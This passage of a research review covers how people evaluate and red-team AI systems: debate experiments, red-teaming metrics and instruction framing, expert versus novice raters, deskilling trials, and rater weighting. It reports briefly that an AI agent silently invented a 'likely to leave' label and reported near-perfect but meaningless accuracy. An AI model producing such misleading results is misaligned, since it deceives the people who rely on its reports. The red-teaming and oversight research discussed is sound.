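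Carro and colleagues tested people on ten scientific and technological subjects, such as supersonic aircraft, and arranged for about half of them to start with a false belief. Each person chose between two statements, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, which were given no hidden text, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate, while with consultancy it went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

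The improvement after debate was significant, but people began below chance and ended only slightly above it. The percentages imply about 92 participants in the debate group and 80 in the consultancy group. At those sizes, the 95% interval for the difference in final accuracy runs from 6 points in favour of consultancy to 24 in favour of debate. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that debate corrected some false beliefs than that it works better than consultancy. In DeepMind's fact-checking trial, showing raters two opposing arguments made little difference.

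Researchers at New York University planned a test with a much wider gap in expertise. They asked people who couldn't program to read a short piece of code and decide which of two outputs it would produce. The judges could search the web and had help from either two AI debaters or a single consultant. The team ran two pilots in 2024, each with five judges, ten debates and ten consultancies, and then dropped the project.

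To test whether debate protects people from a persuasive, dishonest expert, the researchers needed an AI that could play one, and the systems they used did this poorly. On easy questions, GPT-4 Turbo argued so badly for wrong answers that judges were seldom fooled. The researchers switched to harder questions and Claude 3 Opus, but it refused to help if the instructions hinted at deception, and both sides made too many mistakes. They did not regard the outcome as evidence against debate. Claude Opus 4.5's debates in Carro and colleagues' experiment suggest that newer models can play this role better, at least on factual subjects.

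### Giving experts and novices the same aid

None of these chat, critique and debate experiments compared experts and novices who were given the same aid. The chat and debate experiments used lay participants, while the code-review experiments used people who already knew how to program. The essay-grading experiment came closer, but its aid was mainly a score, which a novice can copy without understanding.

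A critic could narrow the gap between experts and novices by pointing out flaws that novices would have missed. If both groups kept all of the critic's valid comments, they would find the same number of real errors, but experts might delete most of the invented ones while novices passed them on. A count of detected flaws would miss this difference. A fair test would therefore need to count both the real and the invented errors that each group reports, on material that includes correct answers as well as flawed ones. Without correct answers, a rater who believed every criticism would look as skilled as one who had checked them.

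## Red-teaming exercises with AI help

A reviewer checks a given answer, with or without an AI critic, but a red-teamer has to decide where to look. Researchers can't score red-teamers against reference answers, as they can with reviewers, because nobody has a complete list of a chatbot's failures. The value of a red-teamer's findings depends on how many failures there are, how serious and varied they are, and whether the developer already knew about them.

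### Measuring a list of failures

A common measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that make the system misbehave. It can hide large differences between people. Suppose a layperson and a pharmacist each make 20 attempts to find failures in a health chatbot, and each succeeds eight times, a rate of 40%.

| Failure | Severity (1–5) | Layperson's successes | Pharmacist's successes |
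|---|---|---|---|
| Rude reply | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Misreads slang for a serious symptom | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Gives the wrong dose for a child | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Misses a dangerous drug interaction | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| Recommends a withdrawn drug | 3 | 0 | 2 |

The layperson and the pharmacist both had a success rate of 40%. Each found three different failures, with only the wrong dose in common, so together they found five. Counting the severity of each failure once gives the layperson 10 points and the pharmacist 13. However, the pharmacist missed the slang, perhaps because she describes symptoms in professional terms, so a developer who hired only her would not have learned about it.

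Suppose both use the same assistant and only follow its suggestions, which lead to the rude reply, the wrong dose and the withdrawn drug. Each might succeed in 12 of 20 attempts, but together they would find three different failures instead of five.

The overlap between lists also gives a rough estimate of how many failures exist. If two people search independently and every failure is equally easy to find, the estimated total is the product of their counts divided by the number of failures they share. Without the assistant, the estimate is 3 × 3 / 1 = 9, so about four failures remain undiscovered. With it, the estimate is 3 × 3 / 3 = 3, which wrongly suggests that none remain.

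Some studies have measured severity and variety directly. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2020), people testing a language model rated the severity of the bugs they found, and the researchers compared total severity as well as the number of bugs. In *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (2022), 12 of 40 users found at least two different bugs with an AI tool that adapted its suggestions, compared with 1 of 40 in the baseline round.

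Someone also has to decide whether each discovery is a real failure. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), an early exercise at Anthropic, participants rated their own success. Such ratings may be good enough for judging insults, but not for checking drug doses. *STAR* (2024) instead matches people to the task by expertise and demographic group, and adds an arbitration step that draws on annotators' reasoning.

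### Who takes part and what they are told

An expert red-teamer may be skilled at attacking AI systems or know a lot about the subject being tested. *Reality Check* (2025) counts work by either kind of expert as expert red-teaming, and recommends adding members of the public to widen the range of risks tested. People with one kind of expertise often lack the other. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) cites research showing that most red-teamers employed by companies have limited proficiency in linguistic, historical, legal or ethical matters.

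Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 38 exercises with human red-teamers and 190 automated methods. They list nine exercises that recruited subject experts, four that recruited experienced red-teamers, two that used crowdworkers and one that was open to the public. One exercise appears in both expert groups, and many appear in none of the four groups. Time limits ranged from 30 minutes to two weeks. Pay ranged from $38 for a short session with people who had personal experience of stereotypes in Korea to $2,000 for ten hours of work by cybersecurity professionals.

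Instructions varied just as much. Some only asked people to make the AI behave badly, while others named a risk and defined its subcategories. To test whether such differences matter, Feffer and colleagues took the instructions from five real exercises and rewrote each to target three kinds of harm at three levels of detail. One set narrowed from loss of autonomy to copyright violations to reproducing a long passage from a particular novel. An AI attacker followed each of the 45 versions, making 100 attacks on each of five models, and another AI judged the responses. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

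| Kind of harm | Broad description | Narrower description | One specific example added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 19.2 | 18.9 | 15.3 |
| Physical | 14.6 | 13.1 | 12.5 |
| Psychological | 20.7 | 16.0 | 22.7 |
| All | 18.3 | 16.1 | 17.3 |

More specific instructions lowered the success rate for autonomy and physical harm. For psychological harm, the most specific instructions worked best. The kind of harm named in the instructions affected success almost as much as the model under attack. A typical difference between kinds of harm changed the odds of success by a factor of 1.24, compared with 1.31 for a typical difference between models. These estimates are rough because they come from only three kinds of harm and five models. However, the main patterns also appeared when the researchers used a leading commercial model as the attacker or the target.

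Instructions with examples had a success rate of 21.7%, compared with 14.4% for those without. Instructions that defined harm had a lower success rate than those that didn't, 15.1% compared with 18.7%. This evidence is weaker because only two of the five original sets of instructions had examples and only two had definitions, so something else about those sets could explain the differences.

Feffer and colleagues conclude that the design of an exercise largely determines what it covers. A report may list no failures of a certain kind because the organisers never told evaluators to look for them. Experts and novices are also hard to compare across exercises because organisers give them different instructions. In two of the five exercises, for example, the cybersecurity professionals could work as they would for a client and were advised to prioritise severe problems, while Anthropic's crowdworkers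 had a list of suggested topics. If the professionals found more serious failures, their instructions could be part of the reason.

The simulations had no human participants, so they don't show how much people's results would change. Experts and novices may also respond differently to the same wording. Feffer and colleagues cite research on design which found that expertise affects how people interpret and question the way a problem is presented.

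### AI help with writing hard cultural questions

In *CulturalTeaming*, Chiu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) studied a mild form of red-teaming in which people write questions about their own cultures that language models answer incorrectly. The participants were students in a university class on language processing, so they knew more about AI than most people.

Everyone could try a question on GPT-3.5, see its answer and confidence, and revise the question as often as they liked. For some students, chosen at random, an AI also turned their one- or two-sentence description of a custom into a multiple-choice question, and GPT-4 then suggested specific revisions. The other students wrote their own questions and had only general tips for revising them. The main comparison is between 15 students with the extra help and 12 without it, all of whom used the system for at least 35 minutes. Leaving out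 people who stopped earlier could have made the groups less comparable.

The extra help from AI suggestions did not significantly speed up the first draft, which took 162 seconds on average with it and 183 without. It seems to have changed what students did next, as those with the suggestions made about seven more revisions, while the others tended to give up on a question and start a new one. Chiu and colleagues report that students with the extra help each wrote 15.7% more hard questions (those that almost none of the nine tested models answered correctly). They also rated the system better for their creativity, at 4.19 out of 5 compared with 3.58. Both differences were only just significant.

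However, the questions written with extra help were no harder for the best models. Across all the questions collected, the nine models averaged 51.4% on those written with extra help and 54.3% on the rest. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, the strongest of the nine but now long surpassed, scored about one point higher on the questions written with extra help. The students may have learned to defeat models like GPT-3.5, which they practised on. But these differences could easily be due to chance, since one set had only 139 questions and the other 113.

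The students still had to supply the cultural knowledge. One asked what is common in Romania after someone in the community dies. GPT-3.5 chose a viewing of the ashes, but the student's answer was eating a special cake called coliva, which was served at every Romanian funeral the student had attended. An AI could turn that fact into a neat question without already knowing it.

Chiu and colleagues suggest that future assistants should also help people think of customs to ask about. That could save effort, but it might also steer people towards customs covered in the models' training data, because a model can't suggest a topic such as coliva if it is missing from that data.

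*CulturalBench* (Chiu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes a larger collection that the team built with the same division of labour. People wrote over 3,600 questions with AI help, and the researchers removed those that did not concern a particular region, leaving more than 3,000. For each region, they recruited five people with the relevant nationality who had mainly lived there before age 18. They kept a question only if at least four of the five agreed on an answer, which left 1,696 questions about 45 countries and regions.

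This check removed over 40% of the remaining questions. Some were probably ambiguous or wrong, so failing them would not have shown a gap in a model's knowledge. Others may have been about customs that vary within a country or that few people know. Removing those would have discarded real knowledge, including some that only specialists have.

People from different places also chose different topics. Food accounted for 38.9% of the questions about Italy, while people from Israel focused more on religion (23.8%). The researchers did not set topics in advance, so that such differences could emerge, and they limited each person to between three and seven questions.

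The experts in these studies were people who had grown up in a culture, with or without formal qualifications. Neither study had outsiders write questions about the same cultures with the same assistant, so neither can show how much of the insiders' advantage would remain if outsiders had the same help.

### Experts and novices with the same assistant

Ribeiro and Lundberg (2022), in *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models*, did give experts and novices the same assistant, AdaTest. It used GPT-3, now obsolete, to suggest test sentences, ran them on the target model and showed the user the likeliest failures. The user kept the valid ones, and AdaTest used them to suggest more. The experiments for the two groups differed in almost every other respect:

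| | Experts | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 10 people with a background in machine learning and language processing | 24 people with no technical background |
| Target | A classifier of positive and negative text, and a text-completion model | A filter for toxic comments |
| Alternative to AdaTest | CheckList, a tool for generating tests from templates | Writing tests by hand and seeing the results instantly |
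| Time per topic | 8 minutes with one tool | 5 minutes by hand, then 10 with AdaTest |
| Increase in failures found per minute | About 5 times | About 10 times |

The novices' larger increase doesn't show that they benefited more than the experts, because the two groups tested different systems and compared AdaTest with different alternatives. The novices also always used AdaTest second. Ribeiro and Lundberg estimate that practice could have raised the novices' results by a factor of 2.5 at most, which would still leave a fourfold improvement.

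The novice experiment also tested one kind of subject knowledge, familiarity with a political group's views. Half the participants were progressives and half were conservatives. They looked for acceptable political opinions that the filter wrongly marked as toxic, first on behalf of one side and then the other. Six other people judged whether they could imagine posting the statements written for their own side. They accepted statements twice as often when the writer shared their politics. Participants had used the same tools for both sides, so the assistance did not make up for being unfamiliar with a group's views. With only six judges, the size of the difference is uncertain.

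In *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs*, Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) tried to build expertise into the assistant. They watched six researchers who had each studied harm from algorithms for more than seven years, and turned their approaches into ready-made requests that less experienced people could edit. Six industry practitioners then used the new version of the assistant to test one of two systems. About 37% of the failures they found came directly from the ready-made requests.

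More experienced practitioners found more failures in one system but not in the other, though only three people tested each. The six created 27 topics of their own, and only two overlapped. The shared assistant therefore didn't lead everyone to the same failures, although some of the variety came from having two different systems to test. Everyone had the experts' requests when using the assistant, so the study can't show whether those requests narrowed any gap between more and less experienced practitioners.

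More recent work has not filled this gap. In *PersonaTeaming* (2026), 11 practitioners red-teamed without AI help and then with it, but the study included no novices. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed records of 30 AI security challenges. Participants solved 69.5% of the challenges on which they used automation and 47.6% of those they attempted manually, but they chose their own methods, so greater skill or persistence among those who used automation may explain the difference.

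No published trial appears to have given expert and novice red-teamers the same assistant on the same target and also tested both groups without it. Such a trial would need to give everyone the same instructions and time limit, and randomly assign them to work with or without the assistant. The target should involve a subject in which expertise could matter, such as medication advice. Researchers could plant some failures in the target and measure the share each person found, then count any other failures separately to see whether people could discover new ones. Specialists who did not know who had submitted each report could then reject false alarms, merge duplicates and rate severity.

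The assistant should also search for failures on its own, to show whether people find any that it misses. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) notes that red-team reports rarely measure what people could do with conventional tools such as web search. The paper is about how much AI helps people cause harm, but the same baseline would be useful here, so the groups without AI should be able to search the web.

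Researchers would also need to combine members' lists within teams of experts, teams of novices and mixed teams. This would show whether recruiting for variety still helps when everyone has the same assistant, and whether the assistant lengthens each person's list but shortens the team's combined list.

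## Workplace trials: does the skill remain when the AI is removed?

Workplace trials mostly measure how well people produce work with AI, not how well they evaluate it. They still matter for choosing evaluators because some retest people without the AI. A novice needs knowledge of her own to catch the assistant's mistakes, and these tests show whether she gained any from working with it.

### Patent lawyers after three months with AI

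*Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?* (Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues, 2026) followed 133 patent lawyers at 11 US law firms for three months. The researchers randomly chose 90 lawyers to receive an AI writing tool from Google for their daily work, while the other 43 kept using their usual legal software. Lawyers with less than seven years' experience counted as juniors, so they were novices only compared with their senior colleagues.

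The lawyers twice drafted patent documents for fictional inventions, and only the AI group could use AI. Everyone then corrected a faulty patent application without AI and listed its strengths and weaknesses. This task is close to an evaluator's job, especially since an AI had written the application. Among other faults, patent lawyers look for words such as "essential", which can needlessly narrow a patent's protection. Two attorneys from an outside firm scored each piece of work without knowing who had used AI.

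The number of lawyers who finished each task in the table comes from Park (2026), *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과*, a detailed Korean summary of the trial. The effects are in standard deviations of the control group's scores. An increase of 0.34 standard deviations is roughly ten percentile points.

| Task | Who could use AI | Finished (control / AI group) | Effect of having the tool |
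|---|---|---|---|
| First draft, after about 10 days | AI group | 35 / 70 | +0.34 |
| Second draft, after about 90 days | AI group | 31 / 67 | +0.38 |
| Review, after about 90 days | Nobody | 29 / 62 | +0.45 for seniors, no average gain for juniors |

Juniors' drafts improved more than seniors' when both used AI. When the AI was removed, seniors who had used it for three months reviewed better than seniors who hadn't, but juniors who had used it did no better on average than other juniors. Autor told Fortune that AI is "a performance equalizer, but a skill-disequalizer" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’*).

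The juniors without AI had also gained three months of ordinary practice, so juniors with AI may still have learned something. The result shows only that the tool added nothing on average to what they would have learned anyway. Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?* also reports that juniors who had used AI produced both more high scores and more low ones. Some may have questioned the tool's suggestions while others accepted them uncritically, but the scores alone can't confirm this.

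Dropout makes the difference between juniors and seniors uncertain. Only 91 of the 133 lawyers completed the full programme, as Nordqvist (2026) notes in *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience*. The two groups lost similar shares, 31% with AI and 33% without, so the tool probably didn't drive people away, although different kinds of lawyers may have left each group. Just 24 juniors did the final review, 17 with three months of AI use behind them and seven without. If scores in each group varied as much as in the control group as a whole, the standard error for the effect on juniors would be:

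√(1/17 + 1/7) = 0.45

The true effect on juniors could then be anywhere from a loss of about 0.9 to a gain of about 0.9, a range that includes the seniors' gain. The same calculation gives a standard error of 0.26 for seniors and 0.52 for the difference between seniors and juniors, which is larger than the estimated difference. Adjusting for differences between firms might make these estimates more precise. Still, the trial is better evidence that AI improves drafts than that it teaches seniors more than juniors.

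Autor (2025), in *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, registered a trial in which up to 350 participants would review drafts at both the start and the end. That plan might have settled more than the final version, because it would have shown how much each person changed. The final version had only one review task. Nobody did that task with AI, so the trial also can't measure the expertise gap between assisted reviewers. Google supplied the tool, paid for the study and employed six of its seven authors, although the finding that juniors gained no lasting skill does not favor the tool.

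### Consultants doing data scientists' work

*Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, by Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, tested people working outside their field, unlike the patent juniors, who were already trained in theirs. The researchers asked consultants at the Boston Consulting Group, most of whom had never written code, to do data science. They randomly gave some of them ChatGPT, then running the now-outdated GPT-4, and 20 minutes of training in using it. The others had 20 minutes of training in using public resources such as Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions. Each consultant then had 90 minutes for each of two tasks.

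Consultants with ChatGPT scored 49 percentage points higher than those without it on coding, 20 points higher on statistics and 17 points higher on a prediction problem. Overall, they scored below professional data scientists. Those who already had some coding skill matched the professionals on coding and statistics but scored well below them on prediction. The data scientists worked without ChatGPT, so the study can't show whether the consultants would have matched experts who also had it.

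Afterwards, everyone answered technical questions without ChatGPT, and the consultants who had used it did no better than the rest. Wiles and colleagues compare ChatGPT to an exoskeleton, which makes people stronger only while they wear it. However, three hours is little time to learn data science, and the comparison group had been studying public resources on the same topics. The trial enrolled 986 consultants, but there were 573 participants according to the paper's abstract, and 487 submitted work according to its main text, so the results cover only the more persistent consultants.

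The consultants who had used ChatGPT were also worse than the others at predicting which problems it could solve. This is more worrying for oversight than that they gained no technical knowledge, because a rater who doesn't know the subject could still do useful work if she knew when to distrust her assistant. A few hours of mostly successful use seems to have made people worse at judging when to do so.

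### Students and the distance from expert answers

*Training novices to think, or giving them LLMs?* (Asirvatham, Betti and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment with more than 1,000 students on a real university assignment. The experiment tested the effects of access to ChatGPT and of training in causal reasoning. One of several outcomes was the expertise gap, measured as how far students' solutions were from experts'. OpenAI, which collaborated on the study with Bocconi University in Milan, concludes in *Better answers, broader thinking* that AI helped students "close an expertise gap".

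Distance from expert solutions measures resemblance, which a gap between two groups' scores does not, and a student can come closer to the experts by submitting what ChatGPT wrote. The measure also penalizes good ideas that no expert had. To find out whether the students had become better judges, the researchers would need to ask them to tell strong solutions from weak ones without ChatGPT.

Bocconi University reports that students with ChatGPT received higher marks, and that students trained in causal reasoning produced ideas that differed more from their classmates'. ChatGPT did not change the diversity of ideas, so a shared assistant doesn't always make people's work more alike, at least when the assignment allows many good answers.

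### Losing skill, keeping it and failing to notice

Several experiments suggest that AI help can leave people worse off once it is removed. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports randomised trials with 1,222 people on tasks such as arithmetic and reading comprehension. People who lost the AI after about ten minutes of help did worse and gave up more often than people who had never had it. The Next Web's *Never-skilling* describes a trial by two Anthropic researchers in which 52 mostly junior software engineers learned an unfamiliar programming library. Those with AI scored nearly two letter grades lower than those without it on a quiz about code they had just written. The largest difference was in debugging, the part of programming closest to evaluation.

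Experienced people can lose skill too. Scientific American reports on endoscopists in Poland who had each performed at least 2,000 colonoscopies. Before they had an AI tool, they found at least one adenoma, a precancerous growth, in 28.4% of procedures. After its introduction, their detection rate on days without it fell significantly. The study compared two periods, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the fall. Still, the result is a reason not to treat the patent trial as proof that seniority protects people from losing skill. The endoscopists may have learned to wait for their tool to mark places on the screen, while the lawyers used a writing tool that they could question.

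The assistant's design seems to affect how well people perform once it is removed. Koch describes a field experiment by Bastani and colleagues with 994 students who practised with one of two AI tutors based on GPT-4. The ordinary version raised practice scores by 48%, but those students later did 17% worse without AI than students who had never had it. A version that made students explain their reasoning before it revealed answers raised practice scores by 127% and greatly reduced the later harm.

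Law students have also used AI without apparent harm. In a short trial by law professor Daniel Schwarcz and his team, students who used AI throughout outperformed those who had it only at the end, according to Midwest Frontier AI, whose writer commented on a draft of the paper. Schwarcz told the American Arbitration Association in *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* that he had long considered impaired judgement to be AI's most important risk. The researchers caution that harm could appear with longer use.

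People may not notice which of these is happening to them. In experiments by Fernandes and colleagues, with 246 and 452 participants, people overestimated their AI-assisted scores, and the usual link between skill and self-knowledge weakened or disappeared. Koch suggests that people judge themselves by the quality of their finished work, which AI makes more similar for everyone. Some of the weakening could be arithmetic, because if AI brings people's scores closer together, there are smaller differences in skill for their self-estimates to reflect.

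Koch expects experts to misjudge themselves less, since they have other evidence of how good they are. Fernandes and colleagues did not test this, but their results count against weighting raters' votes by how sure they feel.

### Equaliser or amplifier

Some researchers think AI narrows the gap between experts and novices because it helps weaker workers most (the equaliser view). Others think it widens the gap because people who already know the subject get more from it (the amplifier view). *AI as Equalizer or Amplifier?* (An, 2025) reviews the evidence for each.

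The best-known evidence that AI narrows skill gaps comes from 5,179 customer service agents, whose productivity rose by 14% on average with AI and by 34% among the least skilled. In an early trial with law students (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*), GPT-4 improved the quality of legal work only slightly and unevenly, and the lowest-skilled students improved most. These experiments compare people in much the same job. As Lichtinger argues in *AI Narrows Performance Gaps*, they reveal little about juniors and seniors who normally do different work, and the gap between a layperson and a cardiologist is even wider.

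An cites a study of 758 consultants as evidence that AI amplifies differences in skill. On a task beyond the AI's abilities, consultants who relied on it did worse than those who worked without it, and less skilled consultants were more likely to rely on it.

Some of the disagreement is over what it means for AI to amplify expertise. Strictly speaking, AI does this only if the gap between experts and novices is wider with AI than without it, even if experts still do better. The invented expert and novice from earlier judge 80% and 60% of items correctly when unaided. With AI, the expert is right on 93% of the items the AI gets right and 45% of those it gets wrong, and the novice on 97% and 15%. If the AI is right half the time, the expert scores 69% and the novice 56%. Both do worse than they did unaided, but the gap shrinks from 20 points to 13. It would exceed 20 points only if the AI were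 right less than about 29% of the time, assuming neither person became more suspicious of such a poor assistant.

### Whether task complexity decides

An proposes that AI narrows the gap between novices and experts on routine tasks with clear criteria, because it lifts novices to a competent standard that experts have already reached. On complex tasks that need judgement, An expects AI to widen the gap, because only an expert can direct and correct its output. An bases the proposal on published research and informal observations of about 10 to 20 colleagues at a software company, and says that few experiments compare both kinds of task in a single design.

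Wiles and colleagues' results fit this loosely, since ChatGPT helped consultants much more with coding than with prediction. But nobody measured the complexity of those tasks independently, and it would be circular to call prediction more complex because novices did worse at it.

Patent drafting is a harder case for the proposal. It takes years of practice, and the graders rewarded qualities such as "strategic ambiguity", which means wording a claim broadly enough to be useful without breaking the patent office's rules. By An's criteria, AI should have widened the gap between seniors and juniors. Instead, juniors' drafts improved more than seniors'. Any advantage for seniors appeared only in the review without AI, so the result depended on whether the researchers measured assisted work or remaining skill. An's framework lists long-term capability as something AI amplifies, but this is separate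 from task complexity.

A writing experiment at a financial technology firm suggests another explanation. It divided employees into three groups by their relevant expertise: web analysts, who were used to such work, marketing staff, and technology specialists. Harvard Business Review (2026) reports that AI sped up unfamiliar work without eliminating the gap between novices and experts. SUFE's *Gen AI Boosts Productivity, But Can't Turn Novices Into Experts*, an article from a Shanghai university's newsletter, reports that with AI, all three groups organised ideas equally well. The marketing staff then wrote articles almost as well as the web analysts, but the technology specialists scored 13% lower. Everyone had the same writing task, so its complexity can't explain why the marketing staff nearly caught up and the technology specialists didn't. The marketing staff's own work was closer to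 writing, which may have helped them recognise a good article.

The answer can also depend on how success is measured. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), Ma, Koedinger and colleagues gave 20 professionals the same AI agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company. The data did not record who had left, and the instructions stated this. Without guidance, the agent made up a "likely to leave" label from some of the data and then used the same data to predict it, so the resulting accuracy of 90% or more was meaningless.

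People who delegated more to the agent completed more of the task but were also more likely to submit an invalid solution. Experts more often broke the problem into parts and checked the agent's work, and finished less as a result. A manager who counted finished sections might therefore conclude that AI had made novices as good as experts, but checking validity could lead to the opposite conclusion. Ma and colleagues also cite research suggesting that AI narrows differences when time is short and favours experts when it isn't. Their own study is too small to be conclusive, and they present it as a source of hypotheses.

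Complexity may matter mainly because it makes an AI's errors more common and harder to see. It doesn't always do so, since a routine task can hide a serious error and a complex one can have an answer that anyone can check. In Ma and colleagues' study, 15 people submitted a trained model, and 11 of those models contained the circular label, even though the instructions had warned everyone that the real label was missing.

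## Choosing, testing and weighting raters who all use AI

A company that hires raters rarely has time to find out what they know without AI. It usually uses scores on items with known answers, or how often raters agree, to decide who may rate and how much each rating counts. Both measures become less informative when everyone uses AI, because a rater can do well on either by following the assistant.

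### Qualification tests and hidden check items

In a qualification test, candidates rate items with known answers before they get paid work. Afterwards, the company mixes hidden check items, also with known answers, into ordinary work, perhaps one in every 20, and removes raters who get too many wrong. Companies have good reason to choose items with clear answers for both, since rejecting someone over a debatable answer is hard to justify.

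But AI is also more likely to get the clear items right. With AI help, the invented expert from earlier is right on 93% of the items the AI gets right and 45% of those it gets wrong. The invented novice is right on 97% and 15%, respectively. The table shows how often each would pass two 20-item tests.

| Test | Expert passes | Novice passes |
|---|---|---|
| Items the AI gets right, pass mark 18 | 84% | 98% |
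| Items the AI gets wrong, pass mark 6 | 94% | 7% |

The ordinary test turns away more experts than novices because experts sometimes reject good advice. A test built from the AI's mistakes separates the two groups well, but it is expensive to make. To find 20 mistakes, the company needs about 133 items with trustworthy answers if the AI is right 85% of the time, and about 2,000 if the AI is right 99% of the time. The company also has to replace the items whenever a new version of the assistant stops making those mistakes.

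A company can test how raters reason. Goldfarb and colleagues give each candidate for their expert panels a mix of pre-scored and ambiguous cases, and assess how thoroughly the candidate reasons rather than whether the answers match their own. Copying a verdict would not be enough to pass, but a chatbot can write the reasoning too, so the exercise is most informative when someone watches the candidate do it or asks follow-up questions.

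### Undisclosed AI use

Many companies try to avoid the problem by banning AI. For *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects, some of which have more than ten thousand workers. Two said that people had lost their jobs for using AI, and one said it happened "all the time". Mercor, which supplied some of the contractors, told Cox that its contracts prohibit using language models to complete projects and that it removes anyone it catches doing so.

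Contractors who use chatbots are difficult to catch. According to an internal document that Cox obtained, reviewers should not use AI detectors, because they are unreliable, and should judge the overall pattern of someone's work instead. Reviewers look for repetitive wording, telltale punctuation and suspiciously fast completion. Most of these signs appear only in written answers, so a contractor who asks a chatbot which of two replies is better, waits a minute and clicks on its choice leaves almost no evidence.

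Researchers who hire crowd workers also receive AI-generated answers. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers for *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* Of the 100 who had collected free-text answers through crowdsourcing, 44 had noticed AI-generated ones. Among those with more than five years' experience of crowdsourcing, 60% had noticed them, which suggests that some less experienced researchers had missed them. The paper also cites a 2023 estimate that 30% to 40% of crowd workers used language models to produce text, and a later study in which 34% of Prolific participants admitted using them for open-ended questions.

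These figures don't show how often people use AI for ratings and labels. They may use it less for these tasks, because clicking an answer takes little effort, or more, because nobody can tell they used it. The survey may also have attracted researchers who had already had a bad experience.

Of the 44 researchers who had noticed AI use, 41 had expected it and 31 had taken precautions, most often a warning about AI or questions to check that workers were paying attention. About a third of the 31 had disabled copying and pasting. Velutharambath and colleagues point out that a warning can give people the idea of using AI, and that disabling copy and paste only makes AI less convenient. Nine of the survey's respondents said they had used generative AI to fill in parts of it.

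Keeping AI out doesn't guarantee good labels. For *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, 165 American crowd workers labelled texts from published political and social research, with copying disabled and several checks for bots. Measured by agreement with the original human labels, their labels were consistently worse than those of language models. The precautions may well have worked, because if most of the workers had secretly copied a good model, their agreement should have been close to the model's.

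A ban therefore leaves a company with raters who are weaker than its AI, and an unknown number of them use AI anyway. If the company provides an assistant instead, it can at least record what advice each rater saw and whether she followed it.

### The market for specialists

Some companies have responded to better AI by replacing general raters with specialists. In September 2025, xAI laid off 500 people who trained its chatbot Grok, about a third of its data annotation team, according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI lays off 500 employees from data annotation team* (2025). xAI told staff by email that it no longer needed most of its generalist "AI tutors". It also announced that it would expand its specialist team tenfold, in fields including medicine and finance, according to Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk’s Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees* (2025).

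The plan may not have lasted. Miller (2026) reports in *xAI Freezes Specialist Hiring for Grok Chatbot Amid Regulatory Pressure*, an article on a small investment site, that xAI paused hiring for that team the following June. Either way, a company's hiring plans show what its managers believed about specialists, not whether specialists produced better data.

Demand elsewhere remains strong. In October 2026, recruiters were offering civil rights attorneys $400 an hour to train models, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026).

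However, the term "expert" is used loosely. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese feature on these workers, follows a former content marketer under the pseudonym Katya. Mercor hired her after an on-camera interview with an AI called Melvin. On her first project, several hundred people wrote sample questions for a chatbot, ideal answers, and detailed grading criteria. The project stopped two days after she joined, and her next task was to rate chatbot conversations, many of them apparently with people in Malaysia and Vietnam practising English. Her professional background was relevant to the first project but much less so to this task.

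### How Dawid–Skene weights raters

Once a company has hired its raters, it still has to combine their answers. A simple majority vote counts everyone equally. A method that the statisticians Dawid and Skene published in 1979 estimates how reliable each rater is and gives reliable raters more weight, without needing any reference answers. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, describe the procedure, which a computer repeats in a loop:

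1. Start with a guess at the right answer to each item, such as the majority answer.
2. For each rater, estimate how often she gives each possible answer when each answer is right. One rater might call 30% of inaccurate sentences "accurate".
3. Use these error rates to work out a new probability for each answer to each item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle.

The basic method treats raters' errors as independent once the true answer is fixed. Under this assumption, two raters who often agree must both often be right. A shared assistant breaks the assumption because it gives raters another reason to agree.

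For items with two possible answers, and raters who are equally accurate on both, the best weight under this assumption is the log-odds of the rater's accuracy, p:

Weight = ln[p / (1 − p)]

With AI help, the invented expert is right 85.8% of the time and gets a weight of 1.80, while the novice is right 84.7% of the time and gets a weight of 1.71. On a panel of one expert and two novices, the novices have a combined weight of 3.42. On 72% of the AI's errors, both novices follow the AI and the expert can't outvote them. The panel corrects 14% of the AI's errors, compared with 45% for the expert alone.

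The company might not notice, because the panel's overall accuracy is 86.6%, slightly higher than the expert's. The two novices make up for the lost corrections by overruling her when she rejects good advice.

Those weights use the raters' true accuracies. Dawid–Skene has to infer accuracy from agreement, and here it would rate the novices well above the expert. The novices agree with each other on 91.2% of items, and each agrees with the expert on 84.9%. If errors were independent and the two answers equally common, any two raters' agreement rate, A, would depend on their accuracies as follows:

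2A − 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1)

This gives (2p − 1)² = 0.824 for the two novices, so p is 95.4%. For the expert, p is 88.4%. The method overestimates the novices' accuracy by more than ten percentage points and the expert's by less than three. Each novice's weight becomes 3.03 and the expert's becomes 2.03, so one novice now counts for more than the expert. Collecting more items would not help, because the error comes from the assumption and not from chance.

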